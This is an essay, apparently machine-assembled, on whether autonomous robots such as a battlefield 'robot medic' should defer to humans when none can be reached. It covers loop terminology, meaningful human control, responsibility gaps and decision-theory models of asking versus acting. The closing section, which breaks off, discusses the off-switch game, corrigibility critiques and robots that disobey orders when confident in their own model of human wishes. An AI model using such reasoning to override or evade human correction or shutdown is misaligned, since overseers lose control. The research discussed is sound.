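# Should autonomous robots defer to humans in life-and-death decisions when no human can be reached?

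## The robot medic scenario and what it asks

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its actions without a human steering it from moment to moment. It can meet an emergency that nobody sent it to deal with. For example, a delivery robot might find an injured person on its route and have to either carry on or stop to help. Whether it should make that decision itself or defer to a human is a question for machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Deferring can mean asking a human and waiting for an answer, or following instructions that humans gave earlier. Deference is easy to recommend when the robot can contact a human, but it is much less clear what deference involves when the robot cannot reach anyone and a life depends on what it does next.

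In the usual example, a robot medic has orders to take urgently needed medication to a nearby field hospital. On the way it comes across a Marine with a fractured leg and must decide whether to abort the mission and help. The example dates from May 2014, when the US Office of Naval Research backed a project on moral competence in robots at Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Matthias Scheutz, the Tufts computer scientist who led the work, described the scenario in the university's release, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014). The project received $7.5 million over five years, as Tucker reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*.

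Suppose the robot stops and examines the Marine. It works out that internal bleeding in the thigh could be fatal without traction, a steady pull that realigns the broken bone. Traction will cause intense pain. May the robot inflict that pain for the Marine's own good?

Versions of the scenario differ in ways that change the choice. In the Tufts version, the robot would abort its mission. In the account from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, it would only delay it. In the version from GCN, a publication on government technology, it would drop its cargo and carry the wounded soldier instead. An abandoned delivery could harm the patients at the field hospital far more than a ten-minute stop. Rensselaer's version also gives the robot a general duty to help wounded American soldiers, with the delivery as a special assignment. These two human instructions now conflict, and telling the robot to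 obey humans doesn't settle which one it should follow. No version specifies whether the robot has a working radio, or includes the facts a human medic would want: how many patients are waiting for the medicine, how long the stop would take, and whether other help is close.

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown and another of the project's leaders, offered a parallel case that explicitly includes a missing human. In an interview with Kevin Stacey for Brown's news service, he asked what a medical robot should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor can't be reached to approve it. The risks are the reverse of those in the Marine's case, where waiting may be fatal and the treatment hurts. Waiting leaves the cancer patient in more pain, but the treatment may be fatal because too much morphine can stop a person's breathing. Malle seems to have leaned towards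 acting, since he later said he was worried by the prospect of a care robot that could not dispense "urgently needed" pain medication without the doctor. But it was the doctor's job to judge whether the patient urgently needed the dose.

A human is also present in both cases. The patient has already made a request, and the Marine may well be conscious and able to agree to the traction or refuse it. But the robot cannot reach a human with the authority, and usually the training, to approve its actions.

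Malle gave two more examples. In one, a rescue robot hears a child and an older adult crying from earthquake rubble and has to pick which voice to follow. This is a problem of triage, sorting injured people by how urgently they need treatment and how likely they are to benefit from it. Paul Bello, who directed the cognitive science program at the Office of Naval Research, similarly told Tucker that even an unarmed robot may have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. In Malle's other example, a self-driving car might stop its drunk owner from taking the wheel while his child is having a seizure. That is a separate problem from having nobody to ask, because the car would be overruling a human who is present.

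The 2014 documents describe what researchers hoped to study, and the newest papers on the project page of Scheutz's laboratory, the Tufts HRI Lab, date from 2019. Military interest has since gone further. Proto (2022) reported that DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a fully autonomous decision tool for battlefield triage. The 2014 scenario is still useful as a thought experiment, but it is not evidence of what any machine can do.

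### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the robot medic tend to mix up three questions:

- What is the right act? (Deliver or stop; apply traction or leave the leg alone.)
- Who should decide?
- What should the robot do if that person is out of reach?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Someone can be sure that the robot should stop for the Marine and still want a human to make the decision, perhaps because the robot may have misjudged the injury or because somebody has to be accountable for the result. Someone can also hold that only a doctor may authorise morphine and have no view on what the robot should do while it waits for the doctor to answer. When GCN asked Scheutz who would decide on the ethical rules for robots, he replied that those who deploy the robots would, and that he expected the rules to conform to national and international law.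 That is a reasonable answer about who writes the rules, but it doesn't settle who decides what to do for this Marine.

People skip the question about being out of reach most often, I suspect because "ask a human" sounds like a complete policy.

The robot will do something even while it cannot reach a human. Standing still and driving on are both choices with consequences for the Marine. A robot's fallback behaviour is what it does by default when contact is lost, such as stopping, returning or carrying on. Every robot has one, whether or not its designers had a casualty in mind when they set it.

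### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the robot needs a human's approval before it takes a given kind of action. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop (some writers prefer "off"), the robot acts without human input. A remotely steered rescue robot has a human in the loop for almost everything it does.

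DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the idea to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. He takes the three-way version from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons, in which an in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* has a more general version, in which the human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes only when an exception occurs. The link with weapons matters because holding fire is normally the cautious course for a weapon that loses touch with its operator, whereas a robot medic that holds back leaves the Marine bleeding.

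DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop the loop vocabulary, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Similarly, the officer who ordered the medicine delivery is in the loop for the errand as a whole, but out of it for the choice to stop beside the Marine, unless the robot calls. The terms are therefore safe to use only when attached to a particular decision.

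He also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. Somebody who taps "approve" without looking at the leg still counts as in the loop. Focusing on the loop also draws attention away from what people did long before the robot met anyone.

In light of that last complaint, it helps to set out what humans can do before, during and after the mission. Beforehand, they choose the task and the fallback behaviour, and they can give advance instructions, which are rules or priorities for cases they foresee. During the mission, they can approve an action, stop one, or change the mission itself (re-tasking). Afterwards, they can review what the robot did, correct its rules and hold somebody to account. That review comes too late for this Marine, though it may help the next one. Scheutz told GCN that his group was working on ways for robots to justify their decisions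 to humans, which would help with the review.

### What each kind of contact loss removes

Contact loss means that the robot and its operator cannot exchange messages in time for the decision. How long a silence must last to count depends on the injury. Five minutes hardly matters for a stable fracture but may be fatal for a patient with a bleeding thigh.

The mildest form is delay, where messages get through late. If the robot waits for approval, the delay harms the casualty. With a human on the loop, the robot doesn't wait, so the delay weakens the supervision instead. The supervisor sees an outdated picture, and an order to stop may arrive after the robot has acted. Besides the signal's travel time, Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), point to the human's own thinking time, the information that never reaches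 a remote supervisor, and the tendency of people who watch largely autonomous systems to get bored and tune out. If the signal needs twenty seconds for the round trip and the doctor needs two minutes to study the leg, the doctor cannot stop anything that the robot finishes in under two minutes and twenty seconds.

An interruption is a temporary break in contact, and the robot usually cannot predict when it will end. The robot cannot get approval during the break, so someone must have decided beforehand how long it should wait. It also hears nothing from its supervisor, whether the supervisor sees no problem or cannot see anything at all. A robot that carries on unless told to stop is therefore unsupervised during the break, even though it is still described as having a "human on the loop". Nor can humans give it a new task, so it will keep hurrying to the field hospital even though the hospital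 may have received its medicine from somewhere else. Once the link returns, humans can reverse some of the robot's decisions, for example by sending it back to the Marine, but they cannot undo a dose of morphine.

Total loss of contact rules out human approval, supervision and re-tasking for the rest of the mission. Decisions that humans made before departure still apply, and humans can review the robot's actions afterward if the robot or its records come back. At first, the robot can't distinguish a total loss from an interruption, so designers can't just write a separate rule for each.

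### Wallach's three levels

How much the robot must work out for itself depends on how well humans could foresee its situation. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who wrote *Moral Machines* with Colin Allen, has a set of distinctions for this, which he explained to Tucker in connection with the 2014 project.

A robot has operational morality when its operator can foresee every situation it may meet and program a response to each. The people who design and use the machine do all the moral thinking. Robohub gives the simple example of a hot iron that shuts itself off after a while. A robot needs functional morality, some form of ethical reasoning of its own, when the operator can't always predict what it will encounter. The level beyond that is full moral agency. In a later talk, Wallach grouped it with human-level intelligence and superintelligence, and said he tries to play down such speculative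 possibilities.

The levels are regions on a continuum more than separate categories. A Yale Scientific profile of Wallach describes two dimensions, autonomy (what a machine has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (which inputs it can use in deciding). A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. The robot medic would need a lot of both.

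The robot medic would not need full moral agency. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, told Tucker that a robot with ethical rules installed "won't really care" and will follow its designer's idea of ethics. He may well be right, and that is a reason not to call the robot a moral agent. But it still has to either stop for the Marine or drive past, even if it doesn't care.

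The robot medic's problem is partly operational, because designers can foresee that the robot may meet an injured person on its route and can write a rule for it. Yale Scientific gives a similar example of a case that designers can anticipate and program for, an elderly patient who refuses medication. Wallach used the same example in his talk, but warned that working out what the robot should do is not necessarily simple. Designers cannot foresee the particular combination of the person's wound, the number of patients waiting and the daylight left. When the right choice depends on these details, the problem becomes functional, because a stored response to "injured person" is no longer enough and the robot needs some reasoning of its own.

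Selmer Bringsjord, who led Rensselaer's part of the project, went further, arguing that no finite set of rules that humans write ahead of time can anticipate every scenario in war. His argument is convincing for lists of specific cases but less so for general rules. "Never leave the route without permission" covers every casualty the robot will ever pass, but some of the resulting decisions will be terrible, and nobody can check all of them beforehand.

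A robot that defers to humans still needs some judgement of its own, because it must recognise when to ask for help. Wallach uses the term "frames problem" for the question of how a system recognises that its situation is morally significant and which information bears on it. If the robot's software classifies the Marine as an obstacle, the robot will steer around the Marine and never call anyone, however good the radio link. The Tufts project planned to address this with a fast first layer of reasoning used only to flag ethically charged situations.

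### The proposal

One response to the scenario is to leave as little as possible to the robot. Humans plan for such cases in advance and give the robot instructions for them. They then monitor the mission and change it when something comes up that they had not planned for.

Much of the appeal of combining advance instructions with live supervision is that the instructions still work when the radio doesn't, and a human watching live can handle a case that no instruction fits. Neither covers an unforeseen case that arises when the robot is out of contact. The robot is then left with a general rule meant for other situations, its fallback behaviour, or whatever reasoning its designers gave it, and the Marine's chances depend on which of these the robot uses.

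## Moral arguments for and against leaving the decision to a human

People who want humans to make life-and-death decisions usually give one of four reasons: machines are not moral agents, some human has to answer for the outcome, humans notice what the rules missed, or nobody can yet confirm that a machine's priorities are the ones its makers intended. These reasons come largely from the debate over autonomous weapons, so they need restating for a machine that finds a wounded Marine. Some hold up better than others when that machine cannot reach anyone.

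### The robot does not care

1. Only a moral agent should decide whether someone suffers or dies.
2. A moral agent has to understand other people and know what suffering is.
3. A robot does neither.
4. So a human should decide.

The second and third steps of the argument come from Noel Sharkey, and they are the basis for his remark to Tucker that a robot with ethical rules won't care. Sharkey did not draw the conclusion about rescue.

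In the US Army Research Laboratory note *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) defend a similar view by imagining John, a man who acts freely and understands right and wrong but is incapable of caring about anything. He would worry his neighbours even if his record were spotless. Rewards and punishments might change what he does, but he is indifferent to being held to account. With robots, it is also hard to say exactly what people would be blaming, because the robot that did the harm may have exact copies, its software may have changed since, or it may run partly on remote servers.

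One can accept all of this and still reject the argument's first step. When the robot is alone with the Marine, no moral agent with authority over the robot will decide at that moment. Sharkey's description of a robot that follows its designer's ethics supports this objection, because it means that a human has already made part of the decision. The question is then whether the designer decided well. The argument still gives a good reason not to blame the robot, and not to rely on it to notice things that people notice because they care, such as fear in the Marine's voice.

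### Somebody has to answer for it

1. When a choice costs a life, some human should have to answer for it.
2. If a robot makes the choice, no human can fairly answer for it.
3. So a human should make the choice.

The second step describes a responsibility gap, a harm caused by a machine for which no human can fairly be held responsible. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, explains how such a gap opens. Each group involved has an excuse that may be true: the designers built only an early framework, the testers found that the system met its requirements, the managers relied on expert advice, and the operators say the system acted by itself.

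Longo also borrows a division of responsibility gaps into four kinds. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the decision to others, and in a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from their institutions. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The last gap matters most for the Marine, because closing the others only helps after he is hurt.

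The reply is that people often answer for things they set in motion earlier. St Amant and colleagues work through a convoy of driverless supply trucks travelling from Kuwait into Iraq. Insurgents on the route stage accidents to halt convoys and ambush them, so the trucks have orders to stop only in an emergency. A young man steps into the road and a truck hits him. The note traces responsibility to people in command, people who built or checked the truck, and people who designed the procedures and training. A person is accountable only if they could foresee the moral stakes and had a better option. If a sudden dust storm blinded the sensors, perhaps nobody is. (In this scenario the truck reports the collision and a human driver turns back to help. A truck out of contact could not arrange that.)

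Involving a human is therefore not always necessary, or enough, to prevent a gap in responsibility. Longo warns of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the system takes the blame for failures of the whole arrangement. A doctor who approves traction after ninety seconds of poor video could easily be blamed in this way.

### Humans notice what the rules missed

1. Rules written before a mission leave out considerations that turn out to matter.
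2. A human who looks at the case can notice them and set the rule aside.
3. A robot that applies the rules cannot.
4. So a human should decide.

The US Army teaches soldiers to check a course of action against the rules, its effects and the circumstances, and then to do a "gut check", according to St Amant and colleagues' summary of *The Soldier's Guide*. For example, stopping at a traffic accident where other vehicles have already stopped may add to the congestion, but it helps ensure that the injured get care. Longo would let a drone swarm search, map and detect hazards by itself, while humans keep authority over rescue priorities, risks to responders and exceptional cases.

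But a human can only notice what reaches them. A remote doctor sees the leg through the robot's sensors and software, and Longo points out that software has already filtered, scored and prioritised what an operator sees. When the link is down, the doctor sees nothing, and the robot and the Marine are the only decision-makers with up-to-date information. Concern for context is the only one of the four arguments that reverses when contact is lost. It becomes a reason to let the robot use what it can observe, because the alternative is a rule from someone who never saw this leg.

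### Nobody has confirmed the machine's priorities

1. People should hand a life-and-death choice only to a decision-maker whose priorities they have confirmed.
2. Good results in testing do not confirm a machine's priorities.
3. Nobody has a better way to confirm them yet.
4. So humans should keep the choice for now.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, retell a well-known example that supports the second step. An algorithm trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

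A robot medic could fail in the same way. Suppose it learned to rank casualties from pictures in which the worst injured lay flat and had visible blood on them. It might do very well in tests and then rank a Marine who is sitting up and bleeding internally as a minor case. Nobody would have told it to give visible blood more weight than danger to life, and nobody could have detected the problem from its test score.

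Deferring doesn't avoid the problem, though, because a robot that misreads the leg may never call the doctor, or may send a misleading report. Its fallback behaviour needs checking too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that in practice people may have to set a threshold for the reliability needed for a given purpose. That threshold can be low for marking the Marine's position on a map and very high for giving morphine.

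This seems the most durable of the four arguments, because it doesn't depend on whether a human is available or on a view about what robots are, though it is also the one that better testing could weaken. How an uncertain machine should decide between asking and acting is a separate mathematical problem.

### Arkin and Malle on the other side

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, bases his case for autonomous robots on how badly humans behave in war. In a 2007 paper that Tucker quotes, Arkin wrote that he did not expect unmanned systems to be perfectly ethical on the battlefield, but was convinced that they could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". One of his reasons was that robots can follow the rules of engagement exactly, while soldiers are inconsistent. Wallach mentioned a different argument for such robots, that they may consider more courses of action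 than a person would.

By September 2014, Arkin was limiting the idea to narrow tasks. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports that he told Army researchers nobody would give machines human moral reasoning any time soon. He recommended tasks for which engineers can define the right actions, such as clearing a room or guarding a perimeter. He also opposed robot armies, even if they were possible, because he thought humans need to be on the battlefield to understand how horrible war is. He still wanted machines to handle some decisions without a human, such as when a weapon is in the last seconds of its approach, the target turns out to look like a school bus, and there is no time to contact anyone.

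Arkin told the same audience that he didn't know how to program a robot to be good, but did know how to build in constraints that make it refuse. Refusing is enough in the school bus case, since the weapon holds off and the children live, but it doesn't help the Marine. Arkin's standard is easier for a robot medic to meet, though, because a weapon has to behave better than a soldier who could have done the job, while a medic with nobody else around only has to do better than its own fallback behaviour.

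In the interview that Stacey (2014) published as *Right from Wrong*, Malle asks people who find moral robots unnerving to consider the alternative, a robot with no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy looking after an ailing mother. He argues that if people build robots with duties of care and a growing capacity to make decisions, they have to make them moral, and that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical".

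Malle's argument depends on the robot being given such duties, and a hospital could decline to give them, for example by keeping the morphine locked until a doctor answers (though the patient would be in pain while waiting). The argument also concerns competence rather than authority. A junior nurse may judge pain very well and still have no right to raise the dose. Malle gives good reasons for a care robot to understand human norms, but he would need a further argument to show that it may act when the doctor can't be reached.

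### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to keep humans responsible without requiring a human at the scene. The phrase "meaningful human control" was already popular in the weapons debate, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. The two philosophers based theirs on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their actions. In that account, the process behind an action must respond to reasons and be the person's own.

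In one example, an agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk. They know they should go and have the right reason to, but their phobia keeps them indoors, so the reason has no effect on what they do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which humans act. This gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

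- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one human involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them to account for those effects.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking, in which a robot's behaviour varies with human reasons, to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a machine. A radio connection is one such link. If control depends mainly on tracking, losing that connection does not by definition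 end control.

### Can control exercised in advance pass both tests?

A robot medic whose only relevant instruction is never to leave the route fails the test for tracking, which is whether its behaviour varies with the facts as the responsible humans would want. If the Marine has a stable fracture and patients at the field hospital will die without the medicine, the robot drives on, and the officer who sent it would approve. But if the Marine is bleeding internally and the medicine can wait until tomorrow, the officer would want the robot to stop, and it still drives on. Its choice in the first case was right only by luck because the robot, like the agoraphobic, does not respond to a strong reason for helping.

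A better instruction is "Stop for a life-threatening injury if the delivery can bear the delay." A robot that follows it acts correctly in both cases, as long as it can detect the bleeding and has information about how urgent the delivery is. So humans can meet the tracking condition beforehand, at least for the reasons they anticipated and the facts the robot can sense.

However, advance instructions cannot meet this requirement when a human's reasons change after contact is lost. Longo says a system must track, among other things, the changing instructions of responsible humans. If a hospital no longer needs the medicine, a robot still hurrying to deliver it has stopped tracking the officer's reasons. Advance control therefore weakens the longer the robot is out of contact.

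The definition of tracking also leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. By the same logic, if an officer thinks about casualties and decides that the delivery matters more than anyone on the roadside, the robot that drives past the dying Marine is tracking the officer's reasons. If the officer never thought about casualties, a robot that makes the same journey is not tracking them. A robot that passes the test has done what a responsible human intended, but that human may still have decided badly.

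Losing contact is less of a problem for tracing, because a human can acquire the necessary understanding before departure. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because he earlier chose to drink. A closer comparison is a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible when the system later leaves him no way to avoid a collision. Similarly, the officer should find out what the robot does when it meets a casualty and nobody answers, and the designers should make that easy to find out.

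Tracing can still fail when different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that the robot often misses internal bleeding, but assume that deciding where to use it is the commander's job. The commander accepts that job but believes that the robot recognises serious injuries. If the Marine dies as a result, no single person both knew the machine's limits and expected to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this pattern for weapons and call it a responsibility gap.

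*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews three control policies proposed for weapons. Under "denied autonomy" a human controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy" humans monitor the system at all times. Both require a communication link. Under "boxed autonomy" a human confines the system to set limits, which still apply when the link fails. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that designers should base the limits on what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, the limits on a robot medic might exclude applying traction even if it is mechanically able to do so.

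### Does tracing settle who is responsible?

The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, can keep enough control over an autonomous weapon even if no human takes part in the attack stage. If they use the weapon in circumstances it doesn't suit, that decision makes them responsible. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

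Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller can be far away in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule can make a commander answerable for a machine that the commander doesn't understand. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether its software resists tampering and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Reliance on computers may also weaken a commander's sense of responsibility. They intend tracing to ensure that someone in the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify who is to blame.

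Tracing a robot's action to a person does not settle whether, or how far, that person is responsible. St Amant and colleagues use foresight and control to identify who might be accountable, but do not offer a way to determine whether a given person is. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An officer who chose the fallback behaviour from a dozen options would therefore bear more responsibility than one who could only choose whether to send the robot as it was.

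Longo's more basic objection is that treating responsibility as control presupposes a human who can always intervene with full awareness of the situation, which real operators can rarely do. He prefers the philosopher Maureen Sie's account, in which people are responsible if they can generally recognise the reasons that apply to their role and answer to others over time, through praise, blame and correction. This account suits the medic's case fairly well, since nobody could have intervened at the roadside, but it relies on institutions to hold the review and act on it.

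Tracing alone therefore doesn't settle responsibility. It identifies people who may be responsible, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and could have changed. Tracing also doesn't protect the Marine, because a robot with a fully documented chain of command can still drive past him if nobody programmed it to stop.

### Killing and rescuing

Sharkey told Tucker that scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example for the project to use, but that extending such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill would trouble him. Longo similarly worries that a system built for casualty triage could quietly be repurposed for surveillance or targeting. That is a reason to restrict how the military later uses the software, but it does not show that the medic should leave the Marine.

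Critics' main objections to autonomous weapons carry over to rescue to different degrees. One is that machines cannot make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between fighters and civilians. A robot medic has an equivalent problem in telling urgent injuries from minor ones. Another is the responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. This can arise just as easily after a failed rescue.

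The remaining objection is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine is. Taken literally, this rules out autonomous rescue, but it also rules out aircraft collision avoidance, where, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, the default in a split-second emergency is to defer to the machine. Few passengers would want that changed. The objection is more plausible if it applies only to machines that choose people as targets, which a robot medic does not do when it stops for a casualty.

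Waiting also usually does more harm in a rescue than in an attack. Asaro demands a human decision before each attack. If nobody answers, the robot doesn't attack, which is tolerable, though soldiers who needed the cover may be harmed by the delay. If the same rule applies to rescues and nobody answers, nobody treats the Marine. If he bleeds to death while the robot waits, the rule contributed to his death. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting someone die, and that may justify some extra caution, but it is a weak excuse for leaving him untreated when humans built the robot and sent it out as a medic.

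Ramiccio's *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles* (2017), a certificate paper at the US Naval War College, treats leaving the wounded behind as itself a harm. He argues that commanders have a moral obligation to use unmanned systems when sending people would be too dangerous, no other option exists and time is short. He also considers the objections from medical ethics that putting a casualty alone on an unmanned vehicle interrupts their care, could amount to abandoning a patient, and exposes them to the risk of a crash. His answers rely largely on automated care systems and better reliability in the future, but he also asks whether failing to recover someone when a machine could do it is abandonment too.

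In these cases, a commander decides to send the machine. Ramiccio defends delegating the work of rescue, but his argument does not extend to letting the machine decide whom to rescue or what treatment to give.

Those further decisions can look more like the weapons case. Too much morphine can kill the patient. In triage, helping one person first leaves another waiting, so a robot that chooses between two casualties affects each one's chance of survival. The case for deference is therefore strongest when the robot itself might cause serious, irreversible harm or must rank one person's life against another's. It is weakest for a holding action, a low-risk step that keeps options open while the robot seeks a human decision. Marking the Marine's position and continuing to call takes little time and harms nobody. Applying traction falls in between. It hurts and could worsen the injury if the diagnosis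 is wrong, but waiting for permission could kill him.

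## The mathematics of asking, waiting and acting alone

Suppose the robot medic has examined the Marine and concluded that traction will probably help, though it may have misread the injury. It can apply the traction, leave the leg alone, or ask a doctor. Decision theory compares these options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Asking scores very well if the doctor always answers, but much worse if the doctor may not.

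### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action worth u to a human, where u may be negative. The human knows u, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot aims to get the best result for the human and has three options. It can act at once, which gives the human u. It can switch itself off, which gives zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The model was designed to study whether an AI system would resist being switched off, but a robot medic deciding whether to wait for a doctor's approval faces much the same choice.

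A rational human allows the action only when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], where E is the expected value. A robot that decides alone must commit before it knows u, so the best it can get is max(E[u], 0), which is never higher. (For the same reason, free information can't lower the expected value of a decision.) If the action might be good or bad, waiting is strictly better, even for a robot that is nearly sure the action is good.

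If traction is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the robot asks, the doctor approves the good case and blocks the bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm the doctor prevents.

All of this gain comes from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot already knew u, a doctor could add nothing except mistakes. But making robots as unsure of themselves as possible would make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that underrates its own knowledge asks when it doesn't need to and does less good, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

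### What silence means

In the game, the human always answers immediately, and asking carries no penalty. Let r be the chance that the doctor answers in time. The value of asking then depends on what the robot does if no answer comes.

If a robot does nothing when no answer comes, asking has an expected value of 6r, where r is the chance of an answer. That beats the 2.8 from acting at once only when r is greater than 2.8/6, or about 0.47. If a robot acts when no answer comes, asking is worth 6r + 2.8(1 − r), which is never below 2.8, so the only drawback of asking is the delay. Both robots follow the rule "always ask a human first", but with a one-in-five chance of an answer, the expected value is 1.2 for the first and 3.44 for the second.

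Acting is the better default here only because traction has a positive expected value. If traction were more likely to harm than help, the robot should not apply it without a human's approval. Real machines rarely make this comparison. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) reports that many systems in remote operations halt, wait or follow a fixed protocol when the link fails.

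Calling the doctor may also cause a loss. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a rule for one simple case: the machine should ask only if the expected benefit exceeds the loss from asking. The expected benefit is the chance that the human has reason to step in, multiplied by the difference between the loss a correction would avoid and the loss to the human from stepping in. In the traction example, if stepping in is a loss of 3 to the doctor, the expected benefit is 0.4 × (8 − 3) = 2. The robot should call only if the loss from calling, including the blood the Marine loses during the call, is less than 2.

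*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the machine can act or ask, and it learns from experience to ask when the risk is high and act when it is low. The original game is the special case in which the human always checks when asked, and either permits the action or shuts the machine down. That condition fails when contact is lost, because nobody checks no matter how often the robot asks.

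A machine also loses more by being switched off when the game lasts several steps. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a critique of the result, points out that in a one-round game the machine gives up only the action itself, whereas in a longer game it also loses every later chance to learn and act. A robot medic that shuts down beside the Marine, for example, loses the chance to deliver the medicine.

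### When the human or the robot's model is wrong

Doctors make mistakes, and they are likely to make more over a poor connection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

They then model a human who errs at random, but less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

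σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to u) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot).

The second term is the loss from deferring if the human's decision were independent of u. The robot does better to defer when it is unsure and the human's answers are reliable, and to decide alone when it is fairly certain and the human is erratic.

The traction example shows roughly how reliable the doctor must be. If the doctor gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the stakes, asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, which exceeds 2.8 when e is below about 0.35. So a doctor who is wrong a third of the time is still worth calling, provided that calling has no downside and the doctor answers.

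*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives orders instead of approving plans. The human knows what matters to them but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The paper compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants and does whatever best serves that estimate. It proves that if the second robot reasons optimally from a correct model, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round, and that full obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. The second robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. It has more to gain in the long run when the human is less reliable, but it also takes longer to learn what the human wants, because the orders are noisier evidence.

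The result depends on the robot's model being right, and Milli and colleagues tested in simulation what happens when it isn't. When they gave the robot irrelevant features to consider, it obeyed more than it should have but still outperformed the obedient robot. When they left out features that the human cared about, it obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had followed every order.

For the robot medic, a feature missing from its model is the more worrying error. The supply trucks in the Army Research Laboratory's example had orders not to stop at accidents because insurgents staged accidents as ambushes. A robot whose model includes injuries and travel time but not ambushes would treat such an order as a human mistake, and would be more likely to stop the more confident it was in its reasoning.

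Milli and colleagues suggest testing the robot's model by having the robot first obey a set number of orders (ten in their simulation) while it records whether the model would have led it to follow each one, judged on that order alone. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience. This advice is of limited use once the link is down, because the robot has no current order to obey and can't ask anyone whether its model is missing something.

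*New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Carey's objection that the off-switch result relies on the machine having correct starting probabilities and a correct account of what humans value. Carey would rather a machine followed shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works properly.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

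The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. At the roadside, the robot can see the leg, while the doctor may know that a helicopter is on its way. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines such cases and finds that a machine should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

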